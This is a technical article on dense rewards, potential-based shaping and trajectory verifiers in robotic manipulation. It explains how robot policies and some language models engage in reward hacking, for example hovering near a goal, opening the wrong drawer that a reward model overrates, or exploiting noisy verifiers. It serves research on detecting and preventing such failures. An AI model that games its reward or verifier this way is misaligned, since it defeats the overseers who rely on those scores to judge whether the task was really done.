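# Dense rewards, independent verifiers and reward hacking in robotic manipulation

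## Dense rewards and independent verifiers in manipulation

In robotic manipulation, a robot uses an arm and gripper to move objects, for example to pick up a cube, open a drawer or turn on a faucet. Engineers often train robots for such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. If the reward comes only when the task is finished, a robot that cannot yet do the task learns almost nothing from it. A dense reward, given at every step for apparent progress, tends to speed up learning, but the robot can sometimes collect this reward without completing the task. A verifier, which separately checks what the robot did, can detect such cases.

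### One task, two rewards

In PickCube, a standard simulated task from *ManiSkill2* (Gu, Xiang and colleagues, 2023), a robot arm has to pick up a cube and place it at a given point in space. The *state* is everything the simulator tracks at one moment, such as the joint angles and the positions of the cube and goal. An *action* is one command to the arm, such as moving the gripper a small distance. The *policy*, usually a neural network, maps the state, or camera images of it, to an action. Running the policy for a full episode produces a *rollout*, also called a trajectory.

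Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) defines the return as the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Text2Reward* (2023), which used language models to write reward functions, set the discount for tasks in the ManiSkill2 simulator to 0.95 with one learning algorithm and 0.85 with another. A reward twenty steps away keeps 36% of its value at a discount of 0.95, but only 4% at 0.85.

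The same study prints the rewards that human experts wrote for PickCube and for a sister task, Lift Cube. Adding the lifting term of one to the other gives a dense reward with four parts:

r = (1 − tanh 5d) + g · [1 + min(h/H, 1) + (1 − tanh 5D)]

Here d is the distance in metres from the gripper to the cube, and g is 1 while the gripper holds the cube and 0 otherwise. The cube's height above the table is h, the height it must reach is H, and its distance from the goal is D. The terms reward reaching, grasping, lifting and carrying. Once the cube is within 2.5 cm of the goal and no joint turns faster than 0.2 radians per second, the reward is a flat 5 instead.

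Suppose the cube starts 30 cm from both the gripper and the goal. At first the robot receives a reward of about 0.1 per step. The reward rises to 0.9 when the open gripper is 2 cm from the cube, and to about 2.1 when the gripper closes on it. Halfway up, with 15 cm left, the reward is about 2.9. The sum stays below 4 until the task is complete, so the completion reward of 5 exceeds the reward at any earlier step.

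Published rewards vary considerably from this pattern. In *ManiSkill3* (2024), one reaching term multiplies the distance by 15 where the formula above uses 5. At 10 cm from the cube, the reward is 0.54 with a multiplier of 5 and 0.09 with 15, so the steeper version gives a distant gripper much less guidance. *FOCUS* (2026) lists six terms for lifting a cube, with a weight of 10 on reaching, 8 on grasping and 15 on having lifted it. In the PickCube reward of *GS-Playground* (2026), closing the gripper has a weight of 20 and success a weight of 10. Designers mostly set such numbers by tuning. Some kinds of added reward provably leave the best policy unchanged, but a sum of hand-weighted terms has no such guarantee in general.

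The matching sparse reward is much shorter. It is 1 if the cube is within 2.5 cm of the goal and the arm is still, and 0 otherwise. A true-or-false test like this on the simulator's state is called a *success predicate*. In *ManiSkill*, Mu, Ling and colleagues (2021) offered both kinds of reward for their tasks. They said they designed the dense rewards because sparse ones are difficult to learn from.

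The difficulty is reaching a first success. Gu and colleagues draw the goal at random from a space of 30 × 50 × 50 cm, and the cube must end up inside a sphere of radius 2.5 cm, which fills less than a thousandth of that space. An untrained policy would have to grasp the cube by accident, keep hold of it, and carry it into the sphere. Until that happens, every rollout returns a reward of zero, which gives the learning algorithm no basis for ranking one failure above another. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested this with a binary reward on a simulated arm that had to push, slide, or pick and place an object. A standard algorithm solved none of the three tasks, even though half of the pick-and-place episodes began with the box already in the gripper.

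Their own alternative to dense rewards was to replay each rollout as though the object's final position had been the goal, which turns many failures into successes at some other task. *RoboBallet* (2025) reports that this worked about as well as a carefully tuned dense reward for teams of robot arms that had to reach target positions.

Pretraining has also eased the problem. Many robots now start from a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions and has already learned from demonstrations. If such a policy sometimes succeeds, its rollouts differ in return, so it can learn from a sparse reward. *π∗0.6* (2025) uses one success-or-failure label per episode. Each step before the last gets a reward of −1, and the last gets 0 if the episode succeeded or a large negative constant if it failed.

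Other results, however, support using dense rewards, even now that pretrained policies are available. In *Where Success Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning a pretrained VLA policy on a binary reward did not converge reliably. *SRPO* (2025) gave failed attempts partial credit for resembling the policy's own successes, and the success rate rose from 48.9% to 99.2% in 200 training steps. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026), PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, often learned nothing useful from simplified sparse rewards within a practical number of trials.

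### What a verifier is

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robots, defines a verifier as a map from a context and a candidate to a score. The context includes the observations, the goal and possibly an instruction in words. The candidate can range from a short burst of actions to a whole policy, and the score can be a yes or no, a number, or something richer. This definition includes dense rewards, which score single steps. The verifiers useful for determining whether a robot did its task are mostly those that judge a finished rollout and return a verdict.

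The failures a verifier can detect depend on how much of the rollout it checks. The PickCube predicate checks a single state and accepts if the cube is in place and the arm is still, whatever happened earlier. If the gripper struck a person's hand on the way to the goal, the last state would not show it, and only a check of the whole trajectory could reject the rollout for it. Wan and colleagues warn that a run can satisfy a final-state predicate exactly and still fail the task.

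Even a final-state check can give the wrong result if it omits a relevant condition. For a similar pick-and-place task, *DrS* (2024) lists a success signal that also requires the object to move slower than 3 cm per second. A test of position alone would accept an object that was only passing through the goal. Trajectory checks can also be wrong, because someone has to specify what an acceptable path looks like or train a model to recognize one.

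### What makes a verifier independent

A verifier is of little use if it repeats the reward model's mistakes, and giving the two separate inputs helps prevent that. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies against learned reward models, neural networks that score a rollout from camera images and an instruction. It then labelled each outcome from the simulator's joint positions and contacts, which the reward models do not receive. A misleading camera angle can therefore cause an error in the reward model's score without affecting the label.

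A verifier should not share errors with the reward it checks, and two outputs of a single model are likely to share them. Robometer, one of the reward models in *CriticHack*, supplies both a progress score and a probability of success, and its published training recipe uses the two together. On a task to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, Robometer's success test passed 73% of the rollouts that did so and 89% of those that failed by opening the upper drawer instead. Auditing the progress score with this test would therefore have missed about nine in ten of the wrong-drawer failures.

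Whether a verifier is independent also depends on whether the policy was optimized against it. A verifier with a few blind spots may judge ordinary rollouts well, because few of them fall in those blind spots. But when a policy trains on the verifier's score, rollouts that fall there earn more reward than they should, and the policy drifts towards them. In *CriticHack*, the simulator's task-completion signal is an independent check on the policies trained with Robometer, but not on the control policies, which used that signal as their reward.

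A verifier's independence from the reward is a matter of degree. In the experts' PickCube code, the success predicate is the condition for the reward of 5 within the dense reward, and both read the cube's position from the same variable. The predicate will still expose a robot that hovers over the cube for a whole episode, but not a fault in how the simulator computes the cube's position. A second reward model that reads the same camera frames is also a doubtful check, because Luo and colleagues found that training against another model, RoboReward-8B, also produced more wrong-drawer failures. A person watching the rollout brings different knowledge, but some of the same gaps remain if they see only the same video.

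*Reward hacking* is optimization that raises the reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended task. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured it in language models by comparing the verifier used in training with a separate reference panel. Under a weak training verifier, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and levelled off. Scores on a medical benchmark independent of both the verifier and the panel peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. The agreement between the panel and the benchmark is better evidence than either alone, because they have less in common with each other than the panel has with the training verifier.

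### When reward and verdict disagree

A rollout can earn a high or a low reward, and a verifier can accept or reject it.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **High reward** | The arm grasps the cube, carries it to the goal and holds still. | Told to open the middle drawer, the arm opens the upper one, and the reward model scores it as highly as a correct rollout. |
| **Low reward** | The arm pushes a faucet handle open without grasping it, under a reward that pays for turning only during a grasp. | The arm never touches the box. |

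The reward is a number and the verifier's verdict usually is not, so the threshold for a "high" reward has to be chosen. Rollouts like the drawer example, which comes from *CriticHack*, are the ones to look for when one suspects reward hacking. The faucet example shows the opposite mistake, where the reward is too low for a method that works. One *Text2Reward* reward function for the faucet task rewarded turning the handle only while the gripper held it. Another version also allowed the robot to push the handle from one side, and the robot succeeded more easily with that version. Setting the reward too low for a working method may slow training or steer the robot away from the method altogether, but it does not make a failure look like a success.

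*Reward misspecification* means that the reward ranks some unintended behaviour above the intended one. Scoring two rollouts is enough to show this, without any training. Reward hacking, by contrast, happens during optimization. A misspecified reward may do no harm if the policy never encounters the behaviour it scores too highly, and hacking can occur even when the ranking looks sound. For example, Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures no higher than successes on the initial policy's rollouts. Training still raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 percentage points and successes by 10.2 points, because both scored higher than the fumbling that made up most of the policy's early attempts.

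An agent can also fail to learn a task from a dense reward. When Andrychowicz and colleagues tried simple dense rewards based on the distance from object to goal, their algorithms solved none of the tasks, and some agents learned not to touch the box. They explained that the reward penalized moving the box the wrong way, so an agent too clumsy to push it properly did best to leave it alone. The reward still ranked a delivered box above an untouched one, and these agents were stuck at a low reward, so their behavior is better described as a failure to learn than as exploiting a loophole.

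The success rate alone often cannot separate these cases. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a robot tasked with placing a frying pan. A fixed policy proposed N candidate actions, and the robot executed the one that a verifier with noisy output scored highest. As N went from 5 to 75, the predicted reward rose from 0.1189 to 0.1957, while the clean reward for the same actions, which excludes the verifier's error, fell from 0.00356 to −0.00135. Task completion stayed near zero throughout, so tracking completion alone would have shown only that the robot could not do the task. The reward curve can also mislead. A PickCube policy that has just learned to reach the cube earns far more reward than before but still never completes the task, which may be an ordinary early stage of learning. One has to look at the rollouts or train for longer to tell.

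### Kinds of evidence

Theory can prove that a given reward makes the wrong behaviour optimal, or rule this out, but it does not establish that a real learning algorithm will find that behaviour. Case reports show that robots have collected the reward without doing the task, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens, because people write up the striking cases.

Tests on recorded rollouts measure error rates by counting how often a reward model or verifier disagrees with trusted labels on a fixed set of rollouts. These rates hold for similar rollouts, but a policy in training soon produces different ones. Training experiments address this problem directly, and they can identify a cause if they include a proper control. As a control, Luo and colleagues trained policies on the simulator's completion signal, with the same starting point, algorithm and budget, and success was the only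 measure that clearly rose. Such runs take a lot of resources, so they tend to cover few tasks. Experiments on action selection take fewer resources. They keep the policy fixed and increase only the number of candidate actions, so any harm comes from the verifier's choices and not from learning. Because the policy is fixed, they cannot show what it would learn if it trained on those choices.

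## Why a dense reward can make the wrong behaviour optimal

Suppose a robot has 100 steps to place a cube and brings it near the goal at step 20. It receives a reward of 0.8 for each step the cube stays there. Completing the task ends the episode and adds a bonus B. If the robot finishes at step 30, it collects 0.8 for ten steps plus the bonus, or 8 + B. If it holds the cube near the goal until time runs out, it collects 0.8 for 80 steps, or 64. Holding the cube there therefore earns more whenever B is less than 56.

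Although the bonus of 20 for finishing is much larger than each reward of 0.8, the best policy is never to finish. A better learning algorithm would only find that policy sooner.

Discounting lowers the bonus needed to make finishing optimal. At a discount of 0.95, hovering is worth about 15.7 from step 20 onward and completing the task is worth about 6.4 + 0.6B, so the bonus B has to exceed about 15.6. In general, the bonus has to exceed the value, at the moment of finishing, of the 70 steps of hovering that the robot gives up, which is 0.8(1 − γ⁷⁰)/(1 − γ). At a discount of 0.85, this is only 5.3. *Text2Reward* used both discounts, and a bonus of 10 makes finishing optimal at 0.85 but hovering optimal at 0.95.

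The rule for ending an episode matters just as much. Under the PickCube reward given earlier, a gripper holding the cube 3 cm from the goal receives about 3.85 per step, and a completed task receives a flat 5. If the episode continues after completion, the robot receives 5 on every later step, so it does best to finish. If completion ends the episode, the robot receives 5 only once, whereas it could hold the cube near the goal and receive 3.85 per step for up to 70 steps. At a discount of 0.95, the completion reward would have to exceed about 75 to make finishing the better choice. An engineer who moved this reward unchanged into an environment that stops at success would therefore make it optimal to hold the cube short of the goal.

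Even a large bonus may not make it worthwhile for an unskilled robot to attempt the placement. Let the bonus B be 100, and suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p and otherwise drops the cube, after which the robot earns nothing. Attempting is then worth 8 + 100p, which exceeds the 64 from hovering only if p is above 0.56. A robot that succeeds half the time therefore earns more by hovering, although it could earn 108 if it learned to succeed every time. Hovering alone does not prove that the reward's optimum is wrong.

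A common-sense fix is to penalise the robot for each step it takes. With a penalty of 1 per step, each step near the goal brings −0.2, and any positive bonus makes finishing worthwhile. But the robot now gains from anything that ends the episode early. Robometer's published training recipe, as Luo and colleagues describe it, has this general form. The reward combines a penalty per step with the predicted progress, and the episode ends once the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. That success test accepts most wrong-drawer failures, so opening the wrong drawer usually ends the episode and stops the penalties too.

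### Potential-based shaping

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to drive a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it drove in circles around its starting point. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a row of positions. Every step has a reward of −1, a step forward adds 3, and reaching the goal adds 100. A step forward therefore gives 2 and a step back gives −1, for a total of 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats these two steps for long enough collects more reward than one that goes to the goal.

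The loop stops paying if each step back costs the same 3 that the step forward earned. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, made this into a general method. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that gives every state a number, typically higher for states closer to the goal. For each move from a state s to a state s′, the robot receives its ordinary reward plus

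F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. (An equivalent result by Porteus dates from 1975, according to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2023).)

The proof takes a few lines. Consider a rollout that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. Its discounted sum of shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

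Each intermediate state adds γᵗΦ(sₜ) when the robot enters it and subtracts the same amount when the robot leaves, so the sum telescopes to the terms for the first and last states. The starting term Φ(s₀) does not depend on anything the robot does. If the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the last term shrinks to zero (*Calculus on MDPs*, 2022). If the episode does end, the designer can remove the last term by setting the potential of the final state to zero. In both cases, the return of every rollout from a given start state changes by the same amount. The expected returns of all policies therefore shift by the same constant, and their ranking, including which policy is best, stays the same.

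The hovering robot's base reward can be the completion bonus B alone, with a potential of 0.8 near the goal and 0 everywhere else, including wherever an episode ends. Without discounting, the robot then earns 0.8 when it brings the cube close, nothing for staying, and −0.8 when the episode ends. Hovering earns 0 in total and completing the task earns B, so any positive bonus is enough to make completion the better choice, whereas the original reward required a bonus of more than 56. With a discount factor of 0.95, the robot earns 0.76 on arrival, loses 0.04 for each step it stays, and loses 0.8 at the end. The discounted total for hovering is again zero, however long the robot hovers.

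The robot still receives a signal when it brings the cube close, which can speed up learning. Klassen shows that shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by Φ(s). If Φ equalled the best return obtainable from each state, all those best returns would become zero, and the robot could choose well by looking one step ahead. Nobody has that function before solving the task, so designers approximate it, for instance by the distance to the goal. *Reward Shaping* reports Wiewiora's 2003 finding that adding Φ to the learner's initial value estimates brings the same advantages.

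The guarantee has a drawback. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if only reaching the goal is rewarded and final states have zero potential, all finite rollouts that miss the goal have the same return. A robot that hovers for 80 steps therefore scores no better over the episode than one that never touches the cube. An algorithm that learns from individual steps can still use the shaping reward given on arrival, but one that only compares the total returns of rollouts gets no help from it.

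Mishandling the potential at the end of an episode can undo the guarantee. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an episode can end in either of two states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with zero reward at any discount above 10/99. Cancelling the last shaping reward would not fix this, because the potential of the state just before the end would then remain in the sum.

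Time limits create the same problem, since a rollout cut off at step 100 ends wherever the robot is. If the designer doesn't set the potential to zero in that final state, the hovering robot keeps its 0.8, and without discounting the bonus has to exceed 0.8. This is harmless here, but it would not be if the potentials were in the hundreds. Grześ notes that the same state can keep its usual potential in rollouts that continue past it.

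The potential does not have to be accurate or stay fixed during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on both facts to improve its potential during training. A learned progress score is therefore an attractive choice of potential, because its errors can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best. This guarantee may not hold in practical training systems. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) names replay buffers and reward normalization among the components that affect whether such guarantees hold. For example, if a buffer stores shaping rewards computed from an old potential, they need not cancel against those from a newer one.

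Shaping also preserves the faults of the base reward. If the success signal accepts the upper drawer when the instruction named the middle one, no potential will correct the error. Rewarding increases in progress has a similar weakness. In one control condition, Luo and colleagues rewarded each step's increase in the simulator's measure of task completion. Without discounting, these increases sum to the final completion minus the initial completion, so the robot gains nothing by lingering. If a learned progress score replaces the simulator's measure, the robot receives whatever score the final scene is given, even if it opened the wrong drawer.

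The hand-weighted sums described earlier generally do not fit the form of F. Ng and colleagues proved that any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies unless one knows more about the environment. A hand-weighted reward may still work in a particular task, but that depends on its numerical values, as it depended on B above.

### When two rewards rank policies differently

A reward can have the right optimum and still be risky to optimize, since training rarely reaches the optimum. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, therefore compare rewards over a whole set of policies. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward and J₂(π) for its return under another. The two rewards are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

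J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from one policy to the other raises the first return and lowers the second. If the set has no such pair of policies, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Suppose the hovering robot has a bonus of 100, and the true reward is 1 for completion and 0 otherwise. The dense reward has the right optimum, but a robot that hovers and never succeeds earns 64 from it, while one that attempts the placement and succeeds 40% of the time earns only 48. This pair of rewards is therefore hackable, and training could move from the policy that sometimes succeeds to the one that hovers. The potential-based version is not hackable, because it ranks all policies exactly as the completion reward does.

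Skalse and colleagues use a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen to show how easily a simplified reward fails. If each clean room is truly worth 1, a proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it omits the kitchen but never reverses a true preference. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards all three rooms equally can also fail if their true values differ enough. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, giving 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above a clean kitchen.

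These examples allow only eight policies, one for each choice of rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that unhackability is much harder to achieve over the set of all stationary policies, which choose action probabilities from the current state alone. Two rewards are unhackable over that set only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

A policy's return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the reward for each pair times the expected discounted number of times the policy visits it. The return is therefore a linear function of the visit counts, and for each reward it increases fastest in one fixed direction across the space of possible counts. Unless two rewards share that direction, some small change in the visit counts raises one return and lowers the other. A set of policies with room for small changes in every direction therefore contains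 two policies that the rewards rank in opposite order.

The result still holds if we consider only good policies, meaning those whose proxy return is within any fixed margin of the best, or only policies that act almost deterministically. A useful proxy that is unhackable without ranking all policies identically is guaranteed to exist only when the set of policies is finite.

The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A robot arm has continuous states, and a verifier that judges a whole path may depend on more than the current state, so the theorem does not cover either directly. The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts pairs of policies that training would never reach, and excellent behaviours that the proxy scores too low, which optimization is unlikely to discover.

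*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition closer to what an engineer would notice. It starts from a base policy and a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

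Whether hacking has occurred then depends heavily on which true reward we choose. In the earlier drawer experiment, training on Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures slightly more than successes. If only successes count, the trained policy is better than the initial one, and no hacking has occurred under this definition. If each wrong drawer cancels out one success, the trained policy is slightly worse on these averages, so hacking has occurred. A company whose robot opens medicine cabinets might well choose the second reward.

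### Low average error and high regret

Luo and colleagues cite Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), who showed that low prediction error in a learned reward does not guarantee low *regret*, the gap in true return between the best policy and the policy that optimization produces.

A reward model can have a small average error and still make the wrong behaviour optimal. For example, an initial policy might produce 1,000 rollouts. The reward model correctly gives 500 successes a score of 1 and 499 ordinary failures a score of 0. In the remaining rollout, the gripper holds the cube at an angle that makes it look in place when it isn't, and the model gives this failure a score of 1.1. The average error is 1.1/1000, or about 0.001. Yet the policy with the highest score repeats the misleading pose every time, so it never completes the task and has the largest possible regret.

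The example needs three assumptions: the test rollouts come from the initial policy, the robot can learn to reproduce the pose at will, and nothing limits the optimization. It also depends on measuring the learned reward's error as an average. Suppose instead that the error in estimated return is at most ε for every policy. The learned reward can then overestimate the return of the policy that maximizes it by at most ε and underestimate the return of the truly best policy by at most ε, so regret cannot exceed 2ε. A developer can measure average error on a few hundred rollouts, but a bound for every policy would have to cover behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

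### Optimization that stays near the initial policy

Many training methods limit how far the policy may drift. They maximize the expected reward minus a penalty,

E[r(τ)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where τ is a rollout, π₀ is the initial policy and KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)] over rollouts from the new policy π. This average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the policies behave identically and positive otherwise. A large β keeps the new policy close to the old one.

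The best policy under this objective has a simple form. Define

πᵦ(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β · KL(π‖πᵦ). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is highest, at zero, when π equals πᵦ. The optimum therefore takes the initial policy's rollouts and multiplies the probability of each by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

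Luo and colleagues use this formula to predict which outcomes training will make more common. For weak optimization, where 1/β is small, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. An outcome with initial share p, mean reward m and overall mean reward M then has a new share of about

p · [1 + (m − M)/β]

It grows exactly when its mean reward exceeds the mean over all rollouts. Whether it scores above or below a success makes no difference.

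Suppose 20% of the initial rollouts succeed and score 0.65, 15% act on the wrong object and score 0.60, and the other 65% fail in some other way and score 0.20. The reward model correctly ranks successes highest, but both successes and wrong-object failures score well above the overall mean of 0.35. With 1/β = 2, the exponential factors are about 3.67, 3.32 and 1.49, so successes rise to 33% of rollouts and wrong-object failures to 23%, while other failures fall to 44%.

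The mean reward rises as optimization continues. Wrong-object failures, which score 0.60, peak at about 32% when the mean reward reaches that same score, at 1/β near 7. After that, successes replace them, and with enough optimization they disappear.

This good outcome depends on every rollout of one kind receiving the same score. Suppose instead that one in thirty wrong-object failures (0.5% of all rollouts) scores 0.95, and the others score slightly lower than before, so that the mean for all wrong-object failures stays at 0.60.

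| 1/β | Success, equal scores | Wrong object, equal scores | Success, a few high scores | Wrong object, a few high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| 2 | 33% | 23% | 33% | 23% |
| 10 | 67% | 31% | 52% | 46% |
| 20 | 78% | 22% | 9% | 91% |

Under weak optimization the two cases are indistinguishable. Under strong optimization the outcome depends on the very top of the score distribution, and a behaviour that began as one rollout in 200 becomes dominant. Success first rises from 20% to 52% and then falls to 9%. The misleading pose in the regret example follows the same pattern, growing from 0.1% of rollouts to only 0.2% at 1/β = 2 but to 98% at 1/β = 100. A stronger penalty limits the damage from rare, badly overrated rollouts, but it does not stop the joint rise in the table's second row.

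The comparison with the overall mean assumes that a wrong-object failure can replace any other rollout. When, for example, the policy reliably picks up one of two cubes and only the choice of cube can change, wrong-object failures should be compared only with successes. With the scores above and 1/β = 2, wrong-object failures would fall from 43% to 40% of the two combined.

The formula also assumes that training can reweight whole rollouts freely, and it assigns zero probability to behaviour that the initial policy never shows. Fine-tuning a neural network can create new behaviour, so Luo and colleagues treat the formula as a first approximation for fine-tuning, though its predictions did well in their experiments.

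Neural networks also depart from the formula because an update that encourages one behaviour changes others. Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 to every rollout it accepts and 0 to the rest, and accepts all correct rollouts and some wrong ones. The formula multiplies the probability of every accepted rollout by the same factor, so the ratio of correct to wrongly accepted rollouts stays fixed and correct rollouts cannot become rarer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analysed the same kind of verifier for language models that learn by following the gradient of the reward, and found that correctness can fall while the reward rises. For example, if acceptance grows from 50% to 60% while the share of errors among accepted answers grows from 20% to 40%, correct answers drop from 40% to 36% of all answers.

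Two effects determine whether that share grows. First, the more errors there already are among the accepted answers, the more they contribute to the gradient, which never lowers their share. Second, changes to the network that favour correct answers over rejected ones may also favour errors over correct answers, or the reverse. If the task is to open the middle drawer, for example, learning to pull a handle might help the arm open the upper drawer more than the middle one, perhaps because the upper handle is easier to reach. Wrong-drawer failures could then displace successes even if the verifier scores the two the same.

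## What a trajectory verifier checks and where it errs

Verifiers for robot rollouts range from a one-line test of the last state to a person watching the video. Each can err by accepting a failed rollout (a *false positive*) or rejecting a successful one (a *false negative*). Wan and colleagues found that, across the verifiers they surveyed, a high score becomes less informative about the task as verdicts take fewer resources to produce and come earlier and more often.

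### Success at any moment or at the end

A final-state predicate, such as the one for PickCube, takes almost no compute to run, but it needs the exact position of each object. A real robot can only estimate these positions from its sensors, so Wan and colleagues say the method works only in simulation. They also note that benchmarks report the success rates of policies far more often than the error rates of the predicates used to judge success.

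The designer of a verifier also has to decide when to apply the predicate. Two studies chose differently on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2021) counted a rollout as a success if the predicate held at any moment. *Chunking the Critic* (Tian, Celik and Neumann, 2025) required it to hold at the final step, to bring the evaluation closer to real-world deployment.

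Suppose the arm pushes a puck onto its target at step 90 and knocks it off at step 120, where it stays off. The any-moment rule accepts this rollout and the final-step rule rejects it. Every rollout that passes the final-step rule also passes the any-moment rule, so on the same rollouts the any-moment success rate is always at least as high. The difference between the two rates is the share of rollouts in which the robot reached the goal but was no longer meeting it at the final step.

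The published results do not show how large that difference is. With dense rewards, Zintgraf and colleagues report success rates of 100% on reaching and pushing and 43% on pick-and-place, where only 9 of 20 training runs learned anything. Tian and colleagues report 86% across all 50 tasks, against 68% for a standard algorithm. The two studies used different tasks and learning methods, so isolating the effect of the rule would require scoring the same rollouts both ways.

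The better rule depends on what the robot does after succeeding. In *ManiSkill-HAB*, a benchmark of simulated household tasks by Shukla, Tao and Su (2024), the robot moves on to the next part of a long task as soon as it completes the current one. The any-moment rule suits this setup, provided the deployed robot can also tell when it has succeeded. If the robot keeps acting until time runs out, the final-step rule better matches the result its owner will see.

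The two rules also respond differently to noise. Suppose a camera-based test wrongly reports success in 0.1% of the frames of a failed rollout, independently from frame to frame. The final-step rule then accepts 0.1% of failures. Over 200 frames, the any-moment rule accepts 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Requiring success for ten frames in a row would remove nearly all of these errors if they were independent, but a misleading view often lasts much longer than ten frames. The any-moment rule is better at avoiding missed successes. If the test misses 5% of the frames that show a completed task, the final-step rule rejects 5% of successes, while the any-moment rule rejects a success only if the test misses every such frame.

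### Labelling events in order

An event check reads the whole rollout and records what happened in what order. Shukla and colleagues built one for Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. In their Pick task, the robot succeeds if it is holding the object, its arm is back in a resting position, it is standing still, and the total collision force on it so far in the episode is no more than 5,000 newtons.

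The simulator supplies the contact forces and shows whether the gripper holds the object. From these, the labelling program records five kinds of event: contact with the object, a grasp, a drop, success, and excessive collisions, which means passing the 5,000-newton limit. The order of events determines the label, as in these examples:

| Events in order | Label |
|---|---|
| Contact, grasp, success | Straightforward success |
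| Contact, grasp, drop, contact, grasp, success | Winding success |
| Contact, grasp, success, drop | Success, then drop |
| Contact, grasp, success, excessive collisions | Success, then excessive collisions |
| No events | Could not reach the object |
| Contact | Could not grasp the object |
| Contact, grasp, drop | Dropped the object |
| Contact, grasp | Too slow |
| Contact, excessive collisions | Excessive collisions |

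The benchmark's main success rate uses the any-moment rule, so it counts all four kinds of success in the table. In the third kind, the robot passes the test, then drops the object and never picks it up again.

The labels also show why a policy fails. In one set of household scenes, a policy trained on nine objects picked up a cracker box in 29% of attempts, exceeded the collision limit in 35% and failed to grasp the box in 28%. A policy trained only on the box succeeded in 72% of attempts, exceeded the collision limit in 17% and failed to grasp the box in 2%. The success rates alone would not show that the second policy had nearly solved grasping but still collided too much.

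Event checks take little compute, but someone has to define the events for each task, and the checks miss any event that nobody defined. The Pick labels, for example, would not distinguish holding a cup upright from tipping it over. The definitions can also have gaps. As printed, the rules assign no label when the gripper touches the object, loses contact and touches it again without ever grasping it, because the "could not grasp" label requires exactly one contact event. The released code may handle this case differently.

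The force limit also has a weakness, because it applies to a running total. A single blow of 3,000 newtons stays within the limit, while a long series of light touches can exceed it. A limit on peak force would catch the blow but miss the touches, so a careful specification might need both limits.

### Passing the predicate in an unsafe way

To test how much their results depended on the limit, Shukla and colleagues lowered it for picking up and placing objects to 1,400 newtons, a figure from industry safety standards. Success rates fell by 5 to 20%, depending on the task, because some rollouts that had counted as successes exceeded the stricter limit.

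The original version of the benchmark had no collision limit for opening and closing fridges and drawers. Shukla and colleagues added a limit of 10,000 newtons, and exceeding it became the main cause of failure on these tasks. A robot that slams into the fridge while opening it could therefore pass under the original rule and fail under the new one.

A predicate can also fail to distinguish between methods. When putting groceries away, the robot's policies released the object within 15 cm of the goal about as often as they dropped it in from further away. The predicate accepts both if the object ends up within 15 cm of the goal. The simulator does not model breakage, so dropping a bowl does not damage it.

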